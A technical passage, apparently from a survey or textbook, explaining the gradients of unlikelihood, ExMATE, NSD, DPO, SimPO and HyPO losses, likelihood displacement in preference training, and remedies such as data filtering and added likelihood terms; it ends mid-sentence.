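Suppose a rejected response contains a correctly placed comma. The model gives a probability of 0.99 to the comma and 0.005 to each of two wrong tokens. One unlikelihood step of size 1 on the logits lowers the comma's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by 0.495. The comma's probability falls to about 0.957, so the chance of a wrong token rises from 1 per cent to about 4.3 per cent.

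These small losses compound over a response. With 100 such positions, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 37 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Real training steps are much smaller, but commas occur in almost every rejected response, so the same push is repeated throughout training.

One step of minimising the comma's log-probability lowers its logit by only 0.01 and its probability from 0.9900 to 0.9899. If the rejected response contains one of the improbable tokens instead, a step on the same loss lowers that token's logit by 0.995 and its probability from 0.005 to 0.0007. The unlikelihood penalty lowers the same logit by only 0.005.

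The unlikelihood penalty therefore mostly harms punctuation and grammar, while minimising log-probability may harm a correct technical term or an unusual name as well as the actual mistake.

### Text that good and bad responses share

Good responses contain commas too, so likelihood training on them might repair the damage. Tuan and Wang analysed when this happens for three losses. Besides unlikelihood and DPO, they studied ExMATE, which also raises the log-probability of good text but penalises bad text by:

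β exp( (1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the bad response and β is the weight. The exponential is the geometric mean g of the response's token probabilities, so the penalty never exceeds β.

The calculation is simplest for a token that appears in both a good and a bad response after the same text. If its probability is p, the likelihood loss raises its logit by 1 − p and the unlikelihood penalty lowers it by αp, where α is the penalty's weight. The net push is 1 − (1 + α)p. For ExMATE, the net push is (1 − p)(1 − βg), apart from a constant factor. For DPO, it is zero because the loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, in which the shared token cancels. The table uses weights α = β = 1 and a geometric mean g = 0.5. Positive values raise the token's logit.

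| Probability of the shared token | Unlikelihood | ExMATE | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.005 | 0 |

With equal amounts of good and bad text, unlikelihood training moves the probability of a token that appears in both toward 1/(1 + α), where α is the weight on the unlikelihood term. With α = 1, that is 0.5, even for a comma that is almost always correct. Keeping the comma at 0.99 requires an α of about 0.01. This may be one reason Mu and colleagues had to use a weight as small as 0.0001 when they penalised wrong mathematical solutions.

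Tuan and Wang wrote their gradients in terms of the probability of the whole response. That probability is close to zero for a response of ordinary length, which would make unlikelihood training seem to raise the probability of nearly all shared text. But the loss is a sum over tokens, so the effect on each token depends on that token's own probability. Their formula for DPO also gives a different result, in which shared tokens lose probability once the good response is more probable than the bad one. The cancellation in the table is exact only until the two responses diverge, because later tokens follow different text.

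In the conversation dataset CausalDialogue, the good and bad examples used the same reply after slightly different preceding lines. On this dataset, unlikelihood training made the model better at telling the two apart, but it predicted the good replies less well than a model trained with the likelihood loss alone. ExMATE improved on both measures. DPO had almost no gradient to learn from and did badly on both.

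### Finding the tokens at fault

Unlearning researchers have tested more directly whether it helps to penalise fewer tokens. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) distinguish forget-specific tokens, such as names and dates, from structural ones, such as function words and punctuation. They tested methods for finding the forget-specific tokens against token-level labels in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. A score of 50 means that a method ranks tokens no better than chance. Ranking tokens by the model's confidence scored 33, so the tokens the model was most confident about were usually the wrong ones to penalise. The unlikelihood penalty weights tokens in the same order, because its push against each token is proportional to p, the probability the model gives that token.

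*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is low when one token is almost certain. The entropy is 0.06 for the comma and would be 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely. In the comparison by Yüce and colleagues, entropy weighting scored about 67, and their own method, which learns the weights during unlearning, scored 75.

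Better targeting was not enough by itself, because the shape of the loss also mattered. Yüce and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget 10 per cent of the authors. They scored it by subtracting the damage to retained knowledge from the amount forgotten, so perfect forgetting with no damage would score 100. Minimising log p directly scored only 39.5, even with the true token labels. Multiplying log p by a power of p, which gives the loss a lowest value, scored 41.5 when every token was penalised and 86.2 with the true labels. These scores come from single runs judged by a language model, but the gap is large.

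### Negative Self-Distillation

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negative Self-Distillation* that plain unlikelihood training would penalise ordinary language along with flawed reasoning, and that it pushes too hard on tokens the model is confident about. To improve mathematical reasoning, they select which tokens to penalise and use a gentler penalty.

Their method, NSD, needs no correct answers and no rejected responses. The model first solves a problem. It then reads its own solution and writes an instruction that describes a careless student, for example one who takes a shortcut and skips a check. Two frozen copies of the original model compute the probability of every token in the solution. The reference copy sees only the problem, and the negative copy also sees the careless instruction. The difference between them sets a gate for each token:

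G = max(0, π_neg − π_ref)

The gate is zero unless the instruction makes the token more likely. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) similarly compares two helper models to choose which tokens to unlearn.

The full loss for a token of probability p is:

L = G/(2 − p) + α π_ref log(π_ref/p)

The fraction 1/(2 − p) comes from applying the function σ to the unlikelihood penalty, since σ(−log(1 − p)) = 1/(2 − p). It lies between 0.5 and 1, and its push on the token's logit is:

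G · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)²

This push is strongest when p is 2/3, where it reaches G/8, and it fades toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With the same gate, the push on the comma at 0.99 is about a hundredth of the push from plain unlikelihood. However, the push is just as weak on errors that the model is almost sure of, so NSD can do little to correct them.

The last term of the loss is meant to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model using only the token the model chose. As published, it always raises that token's probability, with a push of α π_ref(1 − p), so it acts like weak likelihood training on the model's own text. The table compares the comma with a hasty conclusion that the careless instruction makes three times as likely. It uses α = 0.01, as in the experiments, and assumes that the model still matches the reference.

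| | Comma | Hasty conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the instruction | 0.990 | 0.20 |
| Probability with the instruction | 0.991 | 0.60 |
| Gate | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Downward push from the penalty | 0.00001 | 0.020 |
| Upward push from the KL term | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The comma gains slightly and the hasty conclusion loses probability, as intended.

### Whether the gradients explode

The gradient on each logit stays bounded under plain unlikelihood, even for confident tokens, although Pei and colleagues also argue that gradients explode there. The loss −log(1 − p) and its derivative with respect to p, 1/(1 − p), do grow without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 0.9999 the derivative is 10,000. But training changes p through the logits, and the gradient on the token's logit is p, which never exceeds 1. Pei and colleagues derive this result, multiplied by the gate, in their own appendix.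 The gradients on the other logits all have the opposite sign and sum to −p, so they cannot explode either.

Tuan and Wang describe a similar explosion for unlikelihood training, and the same limit applies. Training can still fail numerically if the computer rounds 1 − p to zero. Otherwise, the problem is that training pushes down many words that need no correction, at nearly full strength.

### Results and ablations

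Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on problems from the MATH dataset without using the answers, then tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows the average accuracy gains in percentage points. On-policy self-distillation, the method they set out to improve on, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution.

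| Model size | NSD | 95% confidence interval | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.3 | 0.7 to 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 to 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 billion | 6.0 | 4.0 to 7.9 | 0.3 |

These clear gains for the larger models show that a token-level penalty can improve reasoning. But every penalised token came from a solution the model had just written, so the experiments do not test the penalty on a fixed set of rejected responses.

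The main results also come from a mode in which the models answer without a long reasoning stage. In this mode, NSD raised the 4B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 23.8 to 35.8 per cent, but the model reached 75.8 per cent without NSD when it reasoned at length first. After NSD, the model used about twice as many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Much of the gain may therefore come from bringing out checking habits that the model already had. With the long reasoning stage, the average gain was 3.0 points, and more than half of it came from one benchmark.

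The evidence that the gate finds flawed reasoning is weaker. Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with an unrelated Wikipedia article and reported competitive results. In a version of the training that used the loss as a reward signal, the article gave the largest gain at all three model sizes. The article describes no reasoning error, so the gate may mainly pick out tokens that become more likely when the model is given irrelevant text.

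The gate also left much of its weight on ordinary language. Pei and colleagues divided tokens into task tokens, such as numbers and mathematical symbols, and style tokens, such as punctuation, articles and connecting words. The average gate was 2.6 to 3.5 times as large for style tokens as for task tokens, depending on the prompt. The ratio was higher for two other methods, at 3.9 for entropy weighting and 5.4 for on-policy self-distillation. Some of the weight on style tokens may be useful, because they include words such as "therefore" and "so", which can introduce a hasty conclusion.

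Removing the KL term made training unstable. The 4B model drifted far from the reference, and the average gate dropped sharply around step 120. Pei and colleagues do not report accuracy without the gate or with the plain unlikelihood penalty in place of the bounded one. So their results support the combined method, but do not show how much each change contributed or how badly plain unlikelihood would have done on the same solutions.

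## What pairing and a reference model do in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation trains on the same pairs as the naive baseline that produced gibberish when asked for summaries, but it also compares the model with a reference model. Both methods raise the probability of the chosen response y_w and lower that of the rejected response y_l, but they differ in how strongly they do so.

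### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of training from human feedback, which is a high reward at a limited distance from the reference model:

maximise E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The solution is the target formula for sharpening, with the reference model as the base model:

π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

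For a language model, Z(x) has far too many terms to compute. The established way round this was to train a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward, by taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is unknown but the same for every response to a given prompt.

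The next step needs an assumption about how reviewers choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, makes the probability of preferring y_w to y_l depend only on the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

A response whose reward is one point higher wins 73 per cent of comparisons. Substituting the reward formula puts β log Z(x) into both rewards, and the subtraction removes it. DPO then puts the model in training, π, in place of the optimal π* and minimises the negative logarithm of the resulting probability:

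L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In the four-response example, suppose the reward is 0 for the bad response and 1 for the other three, with β = 1. The optimal model then raises the probability of the good response from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowers that of the bad one from 0.50 to 0.27. Their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is below the true reward by log Z(x) = 0.62, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the true difference of 1.

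When a rejected response has no partner, the unknown term does not cancel. NPO ignores that term. KTO, another method for unpaired data, compares each implicit reward with an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model on average.

### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the frozen reference model contributes no gradient of its own. Writing r̂(y) for the implicit reward β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the gradient for one pair is:

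∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket is the direction of the update, and it is the same as in the naive paired baseline with α = 1. The reference model appears only in the weight σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), so it can change the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises toward 1 if the rejected response's implicit reward increases relative to the chosen one's, and falls toward 0 if the reverse happens. The table's values apply when the probability of y_w has not changed.

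| Change in log π(y_l) since the start | Naive baseline | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −30 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| −60 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.354 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. They credit the weight with keeping the model from degenerating as the naive baseline did.

The weight never quite reaches zero, so with one judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. If reviewers compared the same pair repeatedly and preferred y_w 73 per cent of the time, the loss would be lowest at a difference of 1, and pushing further would raise it. A variant named IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target difference, so the push reverses once the difference exceeds the target. This doesn't seem to help much in practice. In the tests in *SimPO*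 (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), IPO scored below DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark in all four set-ups. A push that fades fast enough may be sufficient for training runs of ordinary length.

### Separating the pair from the reference

DPO pairs each rejected response with a preferred one and also uses a reference model, so its success alone does not show which of the two matters. The table groups losses by whether they use pairing, whether they use a reference model, and whether their push stays constant or fades.

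| Training data | Reference model | Constant push | Fading push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response only | No | Log-probability minimisation: collapse in unlearning tests | Unlikelihood penalty and SimNPO: usable, with mixed results |
| Rejected response only | Yes | Same gradient as without the reference | NPO: slower drift, but no chosen destination |
| Pair | No | Naive paired baseline: gibberish on summaries | SimPO: usable, often better than DPO |
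| Pair | Yes | Same gradient as without the reference | DPO: usable on the same summaries |

The two "same gradient" entries follow from the algebra. Adding a reference model to the naive baseline replaces each log π(y) with log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This only subtracts numbers that training cannot change, so the gradient stays the same. DPO approaches the same behaviour as β shrinks, because its weight then stays near 0.5 however far the pair has moved. A reference inside the log-ratio therefore matters only if the push depends on the size of that ratio. A separate KL term, like the one Abdolmaleki and colleagues used, has its own gradient, so it restrains the model even under a constant push.

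A downward push that fades limits the damage from rejected responses, and pairing adds an upward push on a better response. Adding the model's own answers to D2O produced a large gain, which suggests that the upward push matters even when the downward push already fades and a reference model is present. KTO gives weaker evidence in the same direction. It uses good and bad responses without pairing them, and it scored 2 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the four set-ups of Meng and colleagues.

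It remains unclear whether DPO needs its reference model, or only the fading.

### SimPO, a paired loss without a reference

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to do without the reference model. It keeps the logistic form of the DPO loss but uses the average log-probability per token as its reward:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here γ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. The gradient again pushes y_w up and y_l down, with each part divided by the length of its response. The weight is:

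σ( (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) + γ )

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the settings for one of the paper's models, the weight is 0.73 when the two averages are equal and 0.047 when the rejected response's average is 2 lower. The push fades as it does in DPO, but it depends on how the model currently ranks the two responses rather than on how much the ranking has changed.

The researchers trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts with ranked responses. For the instruction-tuned models, they kept the prompts but had each model write new responses, which a reward model ranked. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

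| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on conversations | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SimPO did not collapse in any of these runs, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small even though nothing in the loss controls it. Other reference-free losses in the comparison also beat the starting models on this benchmark. In each, the push fades or stops at a margin, although most also include likelihood training on the chosen response. This suggests that the fading push is the main safeguard against collapse, but the naive baseline was tested on different models and tasks, and Meng and colleagues also credit small learning rates and varied data for the stability. They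 warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

SimPO's ablations show what else the reference model contributes. Removing the division by length lowered SimPO's win rate on the first Mistral model from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Removing only the margin lowered the win rate to 16.8 per cent.

Without a reference model, the weight a pair gets can depend heavily on the lengths of its responses. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −200 and −100. With β = 0.1 and no reference, a loss on these totals gives the pair a weight of 0.99995, which stays high until the model has made the long response far more probable. If the shorter response is the chosen one, the weight is 0.00005 and the model learns almost nothing from the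 pair. DPO subtracts the reference model's totals, which are also −200 and −100 at the start, so the weight is 0.5 either way. SimPO compares the average log-probabilities per token, which are both −1.

The reference model therefore acts partly as a correction for length. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without dividing by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. A developer can replace the reference model with a different correction, but removing it without a replacement makes the output worse.

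### How much the reference should restrain the model

A controlled comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, is more favourable to the reference model. Removing it from the DPO loss without adding other regularisation did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. They also prove that the reference-free version corresponds to maximising the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The original objective becomes the same thing if the reference gives every response, including gibberish, the same probability.

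The choice of β mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. They also counted how often the models gave the chosen response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
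|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The scores improved as β was lowered, then dropped. At β = 0.005 the Tulu model degenerated even though it had a reference model and trained on pairs. This can happen because the weight falls more slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1 it falls to 0.047 when the gap between the responses has grown by 30, but with β = 0.005 the gap must grow by 600, so the push is nearly constant for most of the training. Liu and colleagues found that smaller values of β also produced more tokens with very large changes in probability.

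Given these results, SimPO may have outperformed DPO only because DPO was badly tuned. Liu and colleagues report that with the best β, DPO overtook ORPO, another reference-free method that had been presented as better. Meng and colleagues did try β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, but they allowed SimPO 12 combinations of its two settings. Other researchers later also found that SimPO scored higher than DPO on the length-corrected measure. DPO does not appear to need its reference model specifically, but the evidence for SimPO's advantage comes mostly from chat benchmarks judged by a language model.

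### Pairs that the reference model ranks the wrong way

DPO can reduce its push while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the model gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace this to pairs where the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, and argue that DPO stops learning from these pairs too early.

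Their argument uses the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response:

Δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

Let Δ_ref be the same gap under the reference model. The DPO weight is σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)). In their example, β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and training has raised Δ to −1. The weight is only 0.119, although the model still assigns the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight here to 0.73. HyPO is identical to DPO on all other pairs.

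Such pairs are common. Even with a reference model already trained with SimPO, about 45 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs had a negative Δ_ref. Their effect depends on β, which is large in the example. At β = 0.1 the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, so DPO would still push at almost its initial strength. The problem is serious only when the reference prefers the rejected response by a wide margin.

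Trained on the same data with the same settings, Llama 3 8B ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4 per cent after HyPO. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the HyPO model's answers in 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons, by coincidence the same figure. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO across benchmarks, but that version of HyPO uses a stronger reference model and an added margin. In their ablation, the change in Δ_ref accounts for about 4.7 of the 8.9 points gained on AlpacaEval 2, and the two additions account for the rest.

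This is reasonable evidence that the change helps, but what counts as "too early" depends on the goal. A model trained for high reward while staying close to the reference should often keep ranking the rejected response first. In the example above, the gap has moved by 2 in favour of the chosen response, so the implicit reward already gives an 88 per cent chance that reviewers would prefer it. DPO has nearly reached the target its derivation sets, while HyPO departs from that target on these pairs to get the ranking right.

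Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of quality. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, both models ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, but at that setting one scored worse and the other degenerated. When the reference model's ranking differs from the preference label, the label may be wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify such errors.

Length is a further complication because Yuan and colleagues compute Δ_ref from total log-probabilities. Δ_ref can therefore be negative simply because the chosen response is longer, as with the 200-token response above, and in that case HyPO discards the length correction that the reference supplied. Consistent with this, HyPO beat SimPO on Mistral 7B Instruct by 7.9 points in raw win rate but by only 0.5 after the win rate was corrected for length. In the other three set-ups, its advantage was still at least 3.5 points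 after that correction, so longer answers cannot explain the whole gain.

### What the loss leaves free

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the reference model as an anchor that keeps updates within a controlled range, but the reference constrains the model less than the derivation suggests. The KL divergence in the original objective covers every response the model can produce. The DPO loss compares the model with the reference only on the two responses in each training pair, and it depends only on the difference between those two comparisons.

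In the four-response example, suppose a reviewer prefers the good response to the bad one and the base model is the reference. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the good response's probability to the bad one's.

| Model | Good | Bad | Mediocre | Gibberish | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| Improved model | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.489 |
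| Damaged model | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.939 | 0.489 |

In both trained models the good response is 60 times as probable as the bad one, so the DPO loss is the same for both models. SimPO's loss is also the same if the two responses are equally long. Adding comparisons with the mediocre response and gibberish would give the two models different losses, but no dataset covers all the responses a language model can write. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that a model can have the best possible DPO loss on a finite dataset while giving almost no probability to any of the chosen responses. Good responses that are missing from the pairs can also lose probability, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss contains no explicit signal to raise it.

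Abilities outside the preference data can decline too. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7 per cent of the GSM8K arithmetic problems before preference training, 49.8 per cent after DPO and 50.7 per cent after SimPO. The drop was about the same with a reference model (DPO) as without one (SimPO). Meng and colleagues offer several possible causes, including the choice of training data, so the drop does not prove this particular weakness.

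Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, tests the design of the Stanford student project, which adds to the DPO loss a penalty on a third response, the reference model's own greedy answer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO alone had a length-corrected win rate of 41.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. The rate was 41.4 per cent with the unlikelihood penalty, 43.9 with NPO and 46.4 with SimNPO. The unlikelihood penalty therefore showed no advantage over DPO alone, unlike in the student project, which used a different judge. Sun chose the best settings on the same benchmark used for the final scores, which may inflate all three penalty results. Sun also leaves open how to recognise greedy answers that should not be penalised.

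## How paired objectives still lose probability on good answers

Because the DPO loss measures only relative gains, it can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose training lowers log π(y_w|x) by 5 and log π(y_l|x) by 20. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2, and the loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ(−0.5 + 2) ≈ 0.20

The loss has fallen from its initial 0.69, so training appears to have gone well, but the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than it was. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had instead risen by 5 and the rejected response's had fallen by 10.

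Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement often does little harm. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model's performance even though both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability. Razin and colleagues point out that mathematics is riskier, because only a few responses to a problem are correct and the lost probability will almost always go to a wrong one.

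### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs long responses or large datasets. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

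| Model | Training pair | Before | Lowest | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" | – |

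When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen token, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite. Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, so it was not the cause either.

### Why similar responses cause displacement

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and each token v has an output vector w_v of the same length. The token's logit is the dot product w_v · h. For one-token responses, the softmax denominator cancels when we compare the chosen and rejected tokens:

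log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = (w_chosen − w_rejected) · h

DPO increases this difference, so a gradient step moves h some distance c in the direction w_chosen − w_rejected. The logit of any token v then changes by:

c · w_v · (w_chosen − w_rejected)

If "No" and "Never" have similar output vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels much of their common meaning. The remaining direction may be mostly unrelated to "No" and may even point toward "Yes".

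As a simplified example, suppose the output vectors are single numbers that express negation: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is −1, so a step with c = 1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 before the step become about 0.415, 0.010 and 0.575 after it. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 43 times as probable as "Never", up from 16 times, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

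Training also changes the output vectors, and this change favours the chosen token. Displacement therefore occurs only when the movement of the hidden state outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove their results for very small steps and make the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden state directly.

Their analysis also shows that the squeezing effect alone cannot explain why chosen responses lose probability under DPO. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect with the hidden state held fixed. In that setting, a paired update raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen token's probability can only rise.

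For longer responses, the hidden states at all positions matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as:

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher score means the model represents the chosen and rejected responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score approximates the exact formula by setting a series of mostly positive coefficients to 1. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

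To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. Training on higher-scoring pairs reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement, so responses with different wording can still cause it.

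### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better than other responses, and a reward model broke ties.

After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates also fell on unseen prompts. The models had written the training responses themselves, so unfamiliar text from another source did not cause the drops.

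The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on the pairs of refusals, or only on the pairs of non-refusals, also reduced refusals.

The proposed remedy is to filter the data. Razin and colleagues divided each sum of hidden states by the length of its response, because the score otherwise tends to rise with the length of the rejected response. They then kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Training with DPO on the remaining pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised the rate less than filtering did.

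Filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. It may be better to collect pairs whose two responses differ more. When the researchers used human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models, DPO did not cause displacement or reduce refusals. They did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following, and they did not try to preserve helpfulness in the refusal experiments.

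### Adding a likelihood term

Filtering changes the data, but a developer can also change the loss so that it rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the ordinary likelihood loss, averaged over the tokens of the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − (α/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x)

They sampled solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct ones with wrong ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the harder problems of MATH. The last row shows the first round of their method, which used the same pairs as plain DPO.

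| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it when the likelihood term was added. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO was not an adequate substitute for the term, reaching only 60.3 per cent accuracy. The rejected solutions were useful too. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much as that of the chosen ones, and it did worse than the combined loss on all three benchmarks.

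The likelihood term matters most once the model ranks a pair well. For a chosen response of 100 tokens and α = 1, it pushes log π(y_w|x) upward with a constant strength of 0.01. With β = 0.1, the upward push from DPO starts at 0.05 but shrinks to about 0.005 when the implicit rewards differ by 3. But the likelihood term does not rule out displacement. In the example at the start of this section, the drop of 5 in the chosen response's log-probability would add only 0.05 to the loss, while the DPO part of the loss falls by 0.49.

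*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares training with and without a likelihood term. At the same point in training, the average log-probability was −126 for chosen responses and −222 for rejected ones with the term, compared with −166 and −350 without it. The term made the chosen responses far more likely but roughly halved the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

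The term's main drawbacks are that it adds a weight to tune and depends on good chosen responses, because it trains the model to imitate them. Pang and colleagues could check responses against correct answers, and they leave open whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the method also outperformed plain DPO in its experiments.

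Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a narrower safeguard, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty depends on the shortfall:

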